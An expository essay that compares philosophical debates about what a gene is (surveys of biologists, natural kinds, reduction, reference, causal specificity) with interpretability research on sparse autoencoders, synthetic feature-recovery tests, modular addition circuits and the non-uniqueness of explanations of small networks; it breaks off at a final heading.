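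Stotz, Griffiths and Knight (2004), in *How Biologists Conceptualize Genes*, reported tentative support for some of their hypotheses about differences between fields. Their caution is appropriate because all the respondents worked at one university, where local teaching and collaborations could have shaped their answers. A difference between geneticists and ecologists in Sydney is some evidence that usage varies by field, but it can't show how common each usage is among biologists generally.

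A follow-up project began in 2002 at the University of Pittsburgh. The university's *Representing Genes* describes how Griffiths and Stotz took the unusual step of bringing philosophers, historians and biologists together before recruiting anyone, to agree on how to turn their competing claims about the gene into questions that a survey could test. This agreement addressed a serious weakness of surveys about concepts: a philosopher whose theory does badly can always reply that the questions misrepresented it. Fogle and Moss were both members of the project, and one group at the first workshop, in January 2003, worked on hard cases. Stotz and Griffiths's *Genes* says both studies aimed to map how the concept varies and find the causes and effects of that variation, rather than arrive at a correct definition.

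A survey of how biologists use the word "gene" cannot show what cells contain. Biologists could all agree on a definition and be wrong about whether anything fits it. They could also disagree even though there is a real unit, because some describe it better than others or because they use one name for several real units. Surveys are much better evidence of whether claims about genes carry over between fields. When biologists in two fields give different answers about the same stretch of DNA, a claim about "genes" that is true in one field may be false, or mean something else, in the other.

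*Experimental philosophy of science*, a paper forthcoming in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, raises a different objection: the gene surveys asked almost exclusively which things count as genes and why, although scientists use concepts for much more than sorting. Researchers who study disinformation, for example, borrow the concept of a virus along with mathematical models of how things spread. A survey that asked them whether a false rumour is a virus would not show how they use the concept. Similarly, a biologist who can't say exactly where a gene ends may still use the concept to choose an experiment or share results with another laboratory.

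The paper's main example is closely related to the question of features. In 2023 the philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery asked psychologists and neuroscientists to read descriptions of a fictional brain-imaging experiment and say whether they agreed with statements about it. The scientists gave clear answers about whether a neuron "responds to" faces, but were much less certain whether its activity "represents" faces. Favela and Machery concluded that brain scientists should reform the concept of representation or give it up. According to the critique, scientists are indeed unsure what counts as a representation, but this doesn't show that the concept is useless.

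It proposes that philosophers borrow methods from cognitive psychology. In one experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, some people read about the mechanisms of a simple system, while others read about the functions of its parts. The two groups then gave different judgments about which parts were responsible for an outcome. Philosophers could give groups of scientists different concepts for the same system and compare how well they do a scientific task. For genes, each group might receive a different annotation of the same stretch of DNA and predict the effects of a mutation. This would test whether one way of dividing the DNA helps biologists more than another, which a survey of their preferred definitions can't show.

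## Are genes natural kinds? The arguments

Testing which division of DNA gives better predictions comes close to testing whether the gene is a natural kind, a category that reflects a division in the world and not only the interests of the people classifying. Gold is the standard example. Its samples share an atomic structure, so a chemist who measures the melting point of one can expect the same of the rest. Objects weighing more than a kilogram also form a clear category, but studying one of them reveals almost nothing about the others. Philosophers disagree about what makes a category a natural kind. The gene fits the strictest account poorly and looser ones much better. The answer may also differ between the general category "gene" and a particular gene, such as the fruit fly gene *white*, which affects eye colour.

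### A hidden essence

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can refer to a natural kind without knowing what its members have in common. Someone points to a sample and calls it "water", and from then on the word applies to whatever has the same underlying nature. Chemists later found that this nature is H₂O, but on this account "water" already referred to H₂O in 1700. The theory suggests an attractive history of genetics, in which early geneticists used "gene" to name something they couldn't describe and molecular biologists later discovered its underlying nature.

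The theory needs a repair first, because pointing at a glass of water doesn't settle which kind the word "water" names. The glass also holds a sample of liquid and a sample of a hydrogen compound. In 2000 Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher proposed adding descriptions. In their version, the speaker has some samples, some counterexamples, and a list of properties that only the samples have. The word then refers to everything with the inner constitution that helps to cause each property on the list.

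Weber, in *Reference, Truth, and Biological Kinds*, applies this to the gene with seven properties that Morgan's group could have used. Genes lie in a line on chromosomes, follow Mendel's rules, show linkage, cross over more often when they are farther apart, complement one another, mutate, and cause heritable differences when mutated. The obvious candidate for a hidden essence is that genes determine the sequence of a protein or RNA, but that doesn't explain the whole list. Genes would follow Mendel's rules whatever they encoded, because those rules result from how chromosomes pair and separate when an organism makes eggs or sperm. Dropping the Mendelian properties from the list doesn't help, because "gene" would then no longer be tied to chromosomes and might cover anything in the cell that affects heredity.

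As a test case, Weber asks whether "gene" already referred to bacterial genes in 1940, before anyone had found them. Bacteria have no chromosomes in the classical sense and don't follow Mendel's laws. When Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed in 1943 that bacteria mutate at random, they warned that the similarity to mutations in higher organisms might be merely formal. A defender of Kripke and Putnam can reply that scientists' beliefs don't determine what their words refer to.

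Weber's stronger objection is that pointing at an example doesn't settle which function a speaker means. A speaker can point at some liquid and mean "that, and everything with the same structure". But a heart has effects other than pumping blood, so a speaker who points at their chest and means "that, and everything with the same function" also has to say which effect counts as the function. Morgan's group could not have specified the gene's role in making proteins, because nobody knew about it yet.

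Genes differ from water in other ways too. A piece of human DNA that works as a gene in a human cell does nothing in most other cells, so whether it is a gene depends on its surroundings. Genes also vary enormously, whereas water molecules are all alike. And "gene" covers a vast number of more specific kinds, much as "species" covers *Homo sapiens* and every other species. These differences are good reasons to give up the idea that genes share a hidden chemical essence, but weaker reasons to deny that biology has natural kinds, since hardly any biological category would meet a standard modelled on water.

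### A cluster of properties

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a kind is a group of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, with no single property being essential. Biological categories can meet this standard. Tigers, for example, resemble one another because they interbreed and share ancestors, and a tiger with three legs is still a tiger. Robert Wilson, Matthew Barker and Ingo Brigandt developed Boyd's account for biology in 2007.

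Molecular genes have a cluster of this sort. They usually have a site where transcription begins, a sequence that the cell copies into RNA, a product with a role in the cell, and signs of past natural selection. The cell's machinery for making RNA and protein keeps the first three together, and selection tends to preserve them. Odd cases such as scattered coding segments are consistent with the account, because it allows members to lack some of the usual properties. The account also fits Fogle's observation that biologists recognise genes by their resemblance to familiar ones.

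The cluster account has trouble treating genes as one kind because they take part in more than one mechanism. The pairing and separation of chromosomes keeps together the Mendelian properties that Morgan studied, such as linkage, while the machinery for making RNA and protein keeps together the molecular ones. In a fruit fly, a single stretch of DNA often has both sets of properties. But a bacterial gene has only the molecular ones, and an enhancer in a fly can behave as a Mendelian gene without encoding any product. The cluster account therefore supports two overlapping kinds better than one, and it gives no reason to call either the real gene.

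### Bellazzi's argument for the molecular gene

Muhammad Ali Khalidi, another philosopher of science, looks for natural kinds among the categories of successful sciences and adds two requirements. The category must be projectible, meaning that what researchers learn from some members reliably holds of others, and it must mark a node in the causal networks of the world. Bellazzi (2023), in *The Gene as a Natural Kind*, argues that the molecular gene passes. The argument has five premises:

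1. A category is a natural kind if it figures in our best science, is projectible and marks a node in causal networks.
2. A gene is a union of DNA or RNA sequences, not necessarily adjacent, that a cell can transcribe (or that take part in transcription) and that encode a particular product.
3. Genes in this sense figure in our best science.
4. They are projectible.
5. They are nodes in causal networks.

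The first premise includes the extra requirements because scientists sometimes adopt categories that turn out to be empty. Hysteria, for instance, was once an accepted diagnosis. For Khalidi, a kind K is projectible if we can infer from something's membership in K that it will reliably have many further properties, P₁, P₂ and so on. The causal requirement explains why these inferences work. Members of a kind share core properties that cause others, and the members then affect other things in regular ways. Virus particles, for example, contain a genome that a host cell can read, which helps cause their cycle of infection. This is why virologists can generalise from the viruses they have studied to new ones.

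Bellazzi supports the last two premises with the yeast gene DCS2. Biologists can expect what they learn about DCS2 in one yeast cell to hold in another, and they can extend some of it to the related genes in mice and humans. The gene's sequence helps cause its own transcription, and the protein it encodes helps regulate the cell's response to heat.

The third premise is secure, but the fourth needs more support than the example gives it. DCS2 is clearly projectible, but that doesn't show that "gene" is. Bellazzi answers that the example generalises because all genes share two properties: they consist of nucleic acid, and a cell can transcribe them into a product. But the second premise already defines genes by these properties, so expecting them in a newly discovered gene is not a prediction. The argument needs properties that follow from being a gene but aren't part of the definition, and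 there are some. A biologist who knows only that a sequence is a gene can expect that some changes to its letters will alter the product, and that the cell will probably regulate when it makes that product. A biologist who knows that the sequence is DCS2 can infer much more.

The fifth premise raises a smaller worry. Bellazzi treats the gene's sequence as a partial cause of its capacity to encode a protein. But having that sequence, in a cell with the right machinery, could equally be the same thing as having the capacity, in which case one doesn't cause the other. The rest of the premise is safe, since genes plainly affect what happens in cells.

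The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Bellazzi builds on the definition Gerstein and colleagues proposed after ENCODE, and takes it to describe something that exists regardless of researchers' interests. But Gerstein and colleagues chose their wording partly so that existing genes could still be counted. Bellazzi also leaves open exactly which stretches of DNA belong to a gene, including whether introns do. By the same reasoning, an exon or a whole transcribed region could probably pass Khalidi's test, because each has regular causes and effects. Passing the test is good evidence that a category tracks something real, but several competing ways of dividing the same DNA could all pass.

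Bellazzi states that the conclusion depends on Khalidi's account. This weakens the conclusion only a little, since philosophers widely agree that natural kinds should support reliable inferences. Bellazzi's decision to set the Mendelian gene aside is a greater limitation, because the conclusion then doesn't cover the unit that Morgan's group mapped. A separate debate addressed whether that unit matches the molecular gene.

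### Matching Mendelian genes to DNA

Philosophers framed the debate as one about reduction. In Ernest Nagel's 1961 model, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's laws plus "bridge principles" that connect their vocabularies. The usual example is the theory of heat, whose laws supposedly follow from the mechanics of molecules once a bridge principle links temperature to the molecules' average kinetic energy. In the late 1960s Kenneth Schaffner argued that a corrected version of classical genetics was reducing to molecular biology in the same way. The bridge principles would identify each gene with a particular DNA sequence.

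David Hull replied in the 1970s that classical and molecular terms match many to many. The classical term "dominant" covers several molecular mechanisms. An allele, or version of a gene, is dominant if a single copy is enough to produce the trait. This can happen because one working copy makes all the enzyme the cell needs, or because an altered protein interferes with the normal one. A single molecular change can also fall under several classical terms. The sickle-cell allele is recessive for severe anaemia, which requires two copies, and dominant for resistance to malaria, which requires only one.

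Kitcher (1984), in *1953 and all That. A Tale of Two Sciences*, went further and argued that none of the three conditions for a reduction is met. First, he thought classical genetics had no laws worth deriving. Mendel's second law, that genes at different places are inherited independently, is false for genes close together on a chromosome. Restricting the law to genes on different chromosomes would mostly fix it, but geneticists had little use for the restricted version because they could work out each case from the behaviour of the chromosomes.

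Kitcher also argued that reductionists cannot formulate a bridge principle that specifies, in molecular terms, what all and only genes have in common. Length doesn't distinguish genes, because some stretches of DNA of any given length are not genes. Start and stop signals don't either, because a mutation can put extra signals inside one gene, and cells don't transcribe every segment that geneticists count as a gene. A reductionist could make a finite, correct list of the sequences of every gene that has ever existed, but it would leave out genes that could have arisen and never did, which a law must also cover.

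Kitcher's last objection was that even a successful derivation from molecular biology wouldn't explain anything better. Genes on different chromosomes are inherited independently because chromosomes line up in pairs, each egg or sperm receives one chromosome from each pair, and how one pair separates doesn't affect how the others do. Any process that pairs things and then separates them in this way would give the same result, whether the forces were electromagnetic or gravitational. He concluded that a molecular account would obscure the important fact with irrelevant detail.

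By 1990 philosophers were citing genetics as a standard case of failed reduction, even in arguments about psychology and neuroscience. Kenneth Waters challenged this consensus in *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won't Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics*. The central reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* explains, is that classical genetics had always been about differences. Morgan's student Sturtevant wrote that a fly needs at least five genes, and probably many more, to make red eyes, although a difference in just one gene separates red eyes from white. Classical geneticists therefore knew that a gene can affect many traits and a trait can depend on many genes. They claimed only that a difference in a gene causes a uniform difference in a trait, given the same environment and the same other genes.

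In one experiment, Morgan's collaborators crossed red-eyed female flies with purple-eyed males, and all the offspring had red eyes. This happened because each offspring received a normal allele from its mother and a purple allele from its father, and purple is recessive. This explanation doesn't depend on what the alleles consist of or how eyes develop. Molecular biologists later found that the two alleles differ in DNA sequence, so a molecular explanation can refer to the same cause. In 1990, they also traced one of Mendel's own traits, wrinkled peas, to a piece of DNA inserted into the gene for an enzyme that helps to make starch. Without the enzyme, a pea contains more sugar and less starch, takes up more water as it grows, and wrinkles when it dries.

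Waters's reply shows that the two levels can match without a definition of "gene" that covers both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* distinguishes identifying each particular biological process with some physical process from identifying each *type* of biological process with a physical type. The purple eyes and wrinkled peas support matches of the first kind, between particular inherited differences and particular changes in DNA. Kitcher's objection to a general bridge principle still stands, but geneticists evidently didn't need such a principle.

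Kitcher's objection about explanation has held up less well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the machinery that pairs and separates chromosomes is remarkably uniform from yeast to humans, and gravity does not pull the chromosomes apart. Dominance would have been a better example, because its mechanisms do vary. But then Kitcher would have to hold that an account of dominance explains inheritance better if it leaves those mechanisms out. Sober (1999) takes the more moderate view that higher-level explanations can be more general and physical ones deeper, and that the choice depends on what someone wants from an explanation.

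The best evidence for a match came in 1964, when Charles Yanofsky and his co-workers compared a genetic map of mutations in one bacterial gene with the protein it encodes. The mutations were in the same order on the map as the amino acids they changed in the protein. Geneticists had made the map by counting recombinants, without reading any DNA, so the agreement would be very surprising if the map were only a bookkeeping device. The result supports realism about the mapped sites, though it doesn't settle where a gene begins or ends.

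### One word, several units

If different methods pick out different units, "gene" may never have had a single meaning. Kitcher's *Genes* centers on reference potential, which is all the ways a community fixes what a word refers to. Scientists want to use a word as their colleagues do, but they also want it to pick out a natural kind and to refer to something they can specify. These aims can conflict, so the same word can refer to different things on different occasions.

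Kitcher's example is a mistake that Sturtevant made in 1913. Sturtevant found no recombination between two eye-colour mutations in flies, *white* and *eosin*, and concluded that they were versions of one gene. A larger sample would probably have shown recombination between them. If "gene" meant a segment that recombination cannot divide, he was wrong. But other geneticists later used the pair as a standard example of variation within a single gene, and in their arguments "gene" referred to a segment containing both sites. The word had gained a second use without anyone choosing to introduce it.

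Benzer's complementation test removed only some of this ambiguity. Suppose that two mutations in the same gene each weaken an enzyme without disabling it. An organism with one mutation on each chromosome may have enough enzyme activity to look normal, in which case a geneticist using the test will assign the mutations to different units. If the geneticist measures the enzyme instead, the mutations will be assigned to the same unit. The number of genes therefore depends on what counts as a trait. Kitcher concluded that chromosomes have several natural divisions, from a single codon to long regions whose products jointly shape a visible trait, so Goldschmidt was wrong to say that they have no natural units and his opponents were wrong to insist on one correct division. Kitcher thought the ambiguity was harmless because biologists can always use a molecular description instead, and he wrote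 that "there is only molecular biology of the genetic material".

Weber agrees that the reference of "gene" has changed, and describes it as floating, meaning that it shifted whenever geneticists took up a new organism or technique. On this view, Morgan's group was talking only about the genes of fruit flies and similar organisms, so before molecular biology it was true to say that all genes lie in the cell nucleus. The same sentence is false today, because "gene" now covers bacterial genes, and bacteria have no nucleus.

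Hartry Field proposed an alternative in 1973, on which the old word "gene" referred partially to several units at once. In a later version by Christina McLeish, a sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on at least one reading. Weber objects that this makes too many sentences true. "All genes obey Mendel's two laws" would be true on a reading restricted to genes that do, yet geneticists knew by 1916 that it was false. Floating reference avoids that result but carries a similar risk, because almost any past theory would be true if historians were free to narrow its subject matter enough. Weber replies that Morgan's group never claimed to describe bacteria, a matter of historical record that limits how far anyone can narrow the subject.

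On Weber's account, the names of individual genes kept their reference even as the general category of gene changed. When Morgan wrote about the *white* gene, for example, he referred to the same class of DNA sequences as a modern fly database does. Similarly, neural network researchers might agree on a particular feature without agreeing on what features are in general.

Griffiths and Stotz distinguish three present-day uses of the word "gene" according to their function. The *instrumental* gene is the factor that geneticists infer when they relate differences in inheritance to differences in traits, as Morgan did. The *nominal* gene is a stretch of DNA that biologists label as a gene because it sufficiently resembles standard examples, which lets laboratories and databases refer to the same sequence. The *postgenomic* gene is the set of sequences, wherever they lie, that together form an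 "image" of a product. Bellazzi classes the nominal gene as a deflationary idea, because using it doesn't commit anyone to a special kind of thing, and starts from the postgenomic gene instead. Biologists can use all three concepts together. For example, a biologist can look up a nominal gene in a database, use it to find the source of a difference in a cross, and then discover that DNA elsewhere also helps specify its product.

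Moss distinguishes the effect-based Gene-P from the sequence-based Gene-D mainly to show that mixing them up can lead to bad inferences. For example, "the gene for cystic fibrosis" is a Gene-P, and more than a thousand different mutations can play that role. They all occur in one Gene-D, which encodes a chloride channel in cell membranes in the lungs, the pancreas and elsewhere. If we know that someone has two copies of the Gene-P, we can make a prediction about disease, but we don't know which sequence they have. We can work out the protein from the sequence of the Gene-D, but not what the protein does for the body from the sequence alone. Moss warns that people who merge the two end up imagining a piece of DNA that contains a trait in advance. In Khalidi's terms, both categories are projectible, but they support different predictions.

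Dupré has broader doubts. He regards it as settled among philosophers of biology that nobody can derive the higher-level sciences from physics, and he cites Hull's many-to-many relation between Mendelian and molecular genes as one reason. He also argues that the parts of a living system can't be understood apart from the whole. What a stretch of DNA does certainly depends on the cell around it. But this counts against genes only if a real unit must behave the same way everywhere, and a heart is a distinct organ even though it pumps blood only inside a body.

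### Causal specificity and the case for DNA

Susan Oyama and other critics question why biologists single out DNA among the causes of a protein. They argue that DNA is one of many causes on an equal footing, since a cell also needs enzymes and raw materials to make a protein. The usual answer is that DNA has greater causal specificity, meaning how finely changes in a cause control changes in its effect. The philosopher James Woodward illustrates the idea with a radio, whose power switch only turns the sound on or off, while each position of its tuning dial can select a different station. The DNA sequence is more like the dial, and the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA is more like the switch.

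Waters combines this idea with that of an *actual difference maker*, a cause that actually varies in the population under study and accounts for variation in the effect. In bacterial cells, differences in DNA account for the differences between RNA molecules. The enzyme that copies DNA into RNA doesn't account for them, because the same enzyme copies many different genes. In more complex cells, the agents that control splicing also make an actual difference to the products. Weber replies that specificity comes in degrees, and that genes are the most specific of the actual difference makers because a DNA sequence can take vastly more forms than a splicing agent can.

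In 2015 Griffiths, Stotz and several colleagues proposed a way to measure this, using information theory:

I(C; E) = H(E) − H(E | C)

Here H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect, in bits, and H(E | C) is the uncertainty that remains once an experimenter has set the cause. If there are n equally likely effects and the cause fixes which one occurs, the specificity is log₂ n. A two-position switch has a specificity of 1 bit. A stretch of DNA that encodes a chain of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, could specify any of 20¹⁰⁰ chains, so its specificity is about 432 bits.

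DNA's enormous score depends on counting every sequence it could have. The fruit fly gene Dscam shows how the score can change when researchers count only actual variation. By splicing together different exons, the fly's cells can make up to 38,016 versions of one protein. If all were equally common, splicing would score about 15 bits. The gene's DNA is the same in practically every cell of the fly, so it scores zero for explaining why two nerve cells have different versions. DNA would usually score far higher for differences between the products of separate genes, or between flies with different mutations.

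Specificity is therefore a good reason to give DNA a central place in many explanations, though not all. It is much less useful for deciding what a gene is. Each letter in a coding sequence can make a specific difference to the product, and so can a group of ten letters or a whole exon, so ranking DNA above most other causes by specificity does not show how to divide it into genes.

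## Tests with known answers: small networks and artificial data

In 1964, Charles Yanofsky compared a genetic map with a protein, two independent records of the same gene that could have contradicted each other. Interpretability researchers have no second record for a large language model, so they cannot check the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against the model's true features. This makes it hard to test whether a method found the true units, even when the labels look sensible.

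Researchers therefore also study cases where they know the answer. They generate artificial activations from directions they chose themselves, or train a network so small that they can examine every candidate explanation. Failures in these tests tend to be more informative than successes. If an SAE misses features in data built to fit its assumptions, researchers have little reason to trust it on a language model. Success shows only that the SAE works when those assumptions hold, and nobody knows whether they hold in a language model.

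### Cubes, eggs and three accurate descriptions

Suppose a network takes pictures of red eggs, blue eggs, red cubes and blue cubes as input, and outputs a word for the kind of object in each. Its designer set the weights by hand so that one layer stores redness and cubeness, and the next layer uses the two separately to choose the word. The first of these layers also stores minor details, such as the furry surface of the blue eggs. A researcher who doesn't know how the network was built studies that layer using twenty pictures, five of each kind.

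The researcher could describe the layer with two property features, red and cube. Four object features, one for each kind, would predict the network's answers just as well. So would twenty features, one for each picture, which amounts to memorising the cases.

This example uses invented numbers to show how an SAE's training objective would rank these descriptions. Redness and cubeness are each 1 or 0. Each kind of object has its own texture, with strength 0.5, and each picture has its own quirk, with strength 0.2. All of these are at right angles to one another. The table gives averages over the twenty pictures, with the sparsity penalty's weight, λ, set to 0.1.

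| Dictionary | Latents | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Total L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and cube | 2 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| One latent for each kind of object | 4 | 0.04 | 1.06 | 0.15 |
| Red, cube and the four textures | 6 | 0.04 | 1.50 | 0.19 |
| One latent for each picture | 20 | 0 | 1.08 | 0.11 |

A lower total is better, so as an SAE gets wider, its latents may switch from representing properties to representing objects, and then single pictures. The six-latent dictionary contains everything the designer built into the layer except the quirks, yet it has a higher total than the four object latents.

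The designer knows that the property description names the variables the network uses, because the next layer reads colour and shape separately. The researcher can't learn this from how well each description fits the twenty pictures, but a new picture might help. For a red pyramid, the property description predicts high redness and low cubeness, while the object description has no entry. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) treats a concept as a set of data points. A group of latents *separates* a concept if it picks out the concept's examples from the rest of the observed data. It *approximates* the concept if it also excludes cases that nobody has observed. A dictionary can separate all four kinds of object in the twenty pictures and still be wrong about a new one.

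The longer descriptions are sometimes useful. Software testers often divide inputs into classes that they expect a program to treat alike and then test each class, and the four object features would support the same approach. A network may also have memorised some facts, such as celebrities' birthdays, because no rule connects them, and one feature for each fact would then be the right description.

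### Three accounts of modular addition

In the cube and egg example, the designer wrote the algorithm. Researchers have also tried to recover algorithms that small networks learned in training. The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that did this with 113 numbers instead of 12. The network had only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so they could check them all.

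The network places each number a on a circle by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa), for a few different frequencies w. To find where the sum of a and b falls on the circle, it can use a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The final layer can then score each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. It was unclear how the middle layer performed the multiplication that the identity requires, because each neuron in that layer can only take a weighted sum of its inputs and apply a ReLU.

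Nanda and colleagues ran every input through the middle layer and found that multiplying the waves together explained its output well. They did not explain how the layer multiplied. After studying other small networks, one of the group suggested that it used the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. For example, 3 × 2 = 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. A ReLU layer can approximate each square with short straight lines, so on this account the neurons would together form two parabolas, one for each square.

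Chun Hei Yip and colleagues replaced that account in 2024, in *Modular Addition Without Black-boxes*. They found that the neurons respond to waves with different phases, φ, and that the layer adds up their outputs much as a student adds up thin rectangles to estimate the area under a curve. The relevant area, with φ running from −π to π, is

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

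The right-hand side is the score for answer c, up to a constant, although the network's score also has a factor that depends on a − b. No neuron has to multiply two waves or trace part of a parabola.

The integral contradicts the parabola account but explains why multiplication described the layer's output so well. All three accounts include the circles, so researchers can reasonably be confident that the network represents numbers as positions on circles. They should be less confident about any basic operation they assign to the middle layer. Researchers had checked every input to this tiny network and still needed two more attempts to explain how one layer worked. Those who report a basic operation in a language model have far less evidence.

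### Planting features and looking for them

Tests on artificial data measure only whether an SAE can recover directions that a researcher has planted. The researcher usually draws the directions at random, adds a few of them together to make each artificial activation, and trains the SAE on the sums alone. The researcher then compares every learned direction with every planted one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Under one common rule, a planted direction counts as recovered if its similarity to at least one learned direction is above 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 26 degrees.

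This rule does not penalise a dictionary for containing many copies of one feature. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, therefore includes a measure of uniqueness. If the best matches for 100 latents include only 60 different planted features, the uniqueness score is 0.6.

SAEs can recover features very well when conditions are favourable. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) planted 4,096 features in a 128-dimensional space, or 32 per dimension. Each of their 100,000 samples was the sum of three random features. They tested a TopK SAE, which keeps only the K strongest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero instead of using a sparsity penalty. They also tested their own method, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), which controls how often each latent is active. Both recovered nearly all the features, which is good evidence that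 heavy superposition doesn't by itself make features unrecoverable.

Real inputs probably don't all contain the same number of features. The 2026 version of Chen and colleagues' study includes an experiment in which the number varied, using 128 planted features and the 0.9 threshold. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that TopK recovered 126 of the features (98.4%) when K was 20 but only 30 (23.4%) when K was 50. This is probably because an SAE with more latents than it needs can rebuild an activation from directions that mix several features, so training no longer pushes it to separate them. GBA recovered all 128 features when its latents covered the right range of frequencies and only five when they covered the wrong range. Researchers can see which setting worked when the features are planted, but with a language model they have to choose one without knowing how many features a typical input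 contains or how common each one is.

Chen and colleagues found a pattern that helps explain these failures. Let f be the share of inputs that contain a feature and p the share that activate a latent. The latent reliably learns the feature only if p falls within a certain range, which is roughly

f ≤ p ≤ the smaller of √f and d × f

where d is the number of dimensions. If a feature appears in one input in 10,000 and the space has 50 dimensions, a suitable latent is active on somewhere between one input in 10,000 and one in 200. With only five dimensions, the upper limit falls to one in 2,000. Crowding more features into fewer dimensions therefore leaves less room for error. Uneven frequencies cause trouble too. When half the features were less than 30% as common as the other half, a simpler version of GBA with one target frequency recovered far fewer of them, while full GBA still found a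 good share.

An SAE can also reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that it has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 features planted in 100 dimensions. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time, to match the planted data. Three widely used designs accounted for 67% to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them when they were equally common. When some were more common than others, every design found only the most frequent ones.

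Even a latent with the right direction can give the wrong strength. In an example from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the strongest feature has a true strength of 1.0, but the SAE shrinks it so much that another feature, with a reading of only 0.5, appears strongest. The more a feature overlaps with others, the more it shrinks. According to the paper's mathematical analysis, SAEs generally recover all the true features in full only if those features are extremely sparse.

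### When many explanations fit

A planted feature has one right answer, but a trained network may have many explanations that meet the usual standards equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions could together determine its value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable.

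They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Both always give the right answer, but their intermediate steps differ, so it makes sense to ask which one the network uses.

The network was small enough for the researchers to list every circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 labelings in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

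They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could correspond to each intermediate step. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. This method is based on the theory of causal abstraction. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

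Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one either. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A network with more to do may have less spare capacity to support rival explanations. This is some reason for hope about language models, which do many things, but they are also vastly larger than these networks.

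These counts probably overstate the problem for more complex tasks. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, which do little to constrain each neuron's label. A circuit that works after everything else is deleted also may not be the one the whole network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards that would require an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and justify leaving any part out. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, so the problem is not confined to logic gates.

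They also question whether uniqueness is necessary. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. An instrumentalist could likewise accept several explanations of a network if they predict its behavior equally well. A feature realist needs a further reason to think that one of them identifies the variables the network computes with.

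### Assumptions that make the answer unique

One way to get uniqueness back is to assume more about the activations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. They suppose that there are M features in total and that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most K feature directions, with no negative weights. They add two conditions:

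- The directions are distinct enough that two different combinations of up to K features never produce the same activation.
- The data are rich, meaning that every set of K features occurs together at many different strengths. More exactly, the activations for each set must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional spaces, such as a few lines within a plane.

They then compare this dictionary with any other that has similarly distinct directions and rebuilds every activation exactly. If the other dictionary also has M latents and uses at most K at a time, it must contain the same features, though perhaps in a different order. Whatever its size, the other dictionary must sometimes use at least K latents at once, or at least 2K if it has fewer than M latents in total.

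They use an example from language to show why. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree" to save a little effort. But to describe a tree without a sidewalk, this person would have to say something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which is longer than "tree". Separate words are therefore more useful to someone who also sees trees and sidewalks apart.

The theorem does not apply to the cube and egg network because twenty pictures aren't rich data. Each activation lies on its own line, so a dictionary with one latent for each picture can reconstruct each activation with a single active latent. The theorem also doesn't rule out a dictionary that has more than M latents and uses K at a time, which is the case that matters when latents split in larger SAEs.

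Chen and colleagues proved a theorem that allows for splitting and doesn't require knowing the number of features in advance. It assumes that each input contains only a few features, that features are reasonably strong when present and seldom occur together, and that their directions barely overlap. Any other dictionary that meets these conditions must contain, to a close approximation, either the same features or finer pieces of them. The true features form the smallest such dictionary.

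The condition on how often features can occur together is strict. For any two features, the share of one feature's appearances that also include the other must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. In a simulation with 256 features, this threshold was about 6%, and recovery dropped sharply as the overlap approached it. With a hundred thousand features, the threshold would be about 0.3%. Language seems likely to break this condition often. For example, texts that mention the Golden Gate Bridge frequently mention San Francisco.

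These theorems show that a canonical decomposition is at least a coherent idea, but not that a language model has one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove atomic features exist, and that a sceptic could treat such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumptions. They also point out that nobody can disentangle two features that always occur together in the data. Their theory predicts which latents should recur when researchers train SAEs of different sizes, so it can be tested on real models.

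### Circles and other curved features

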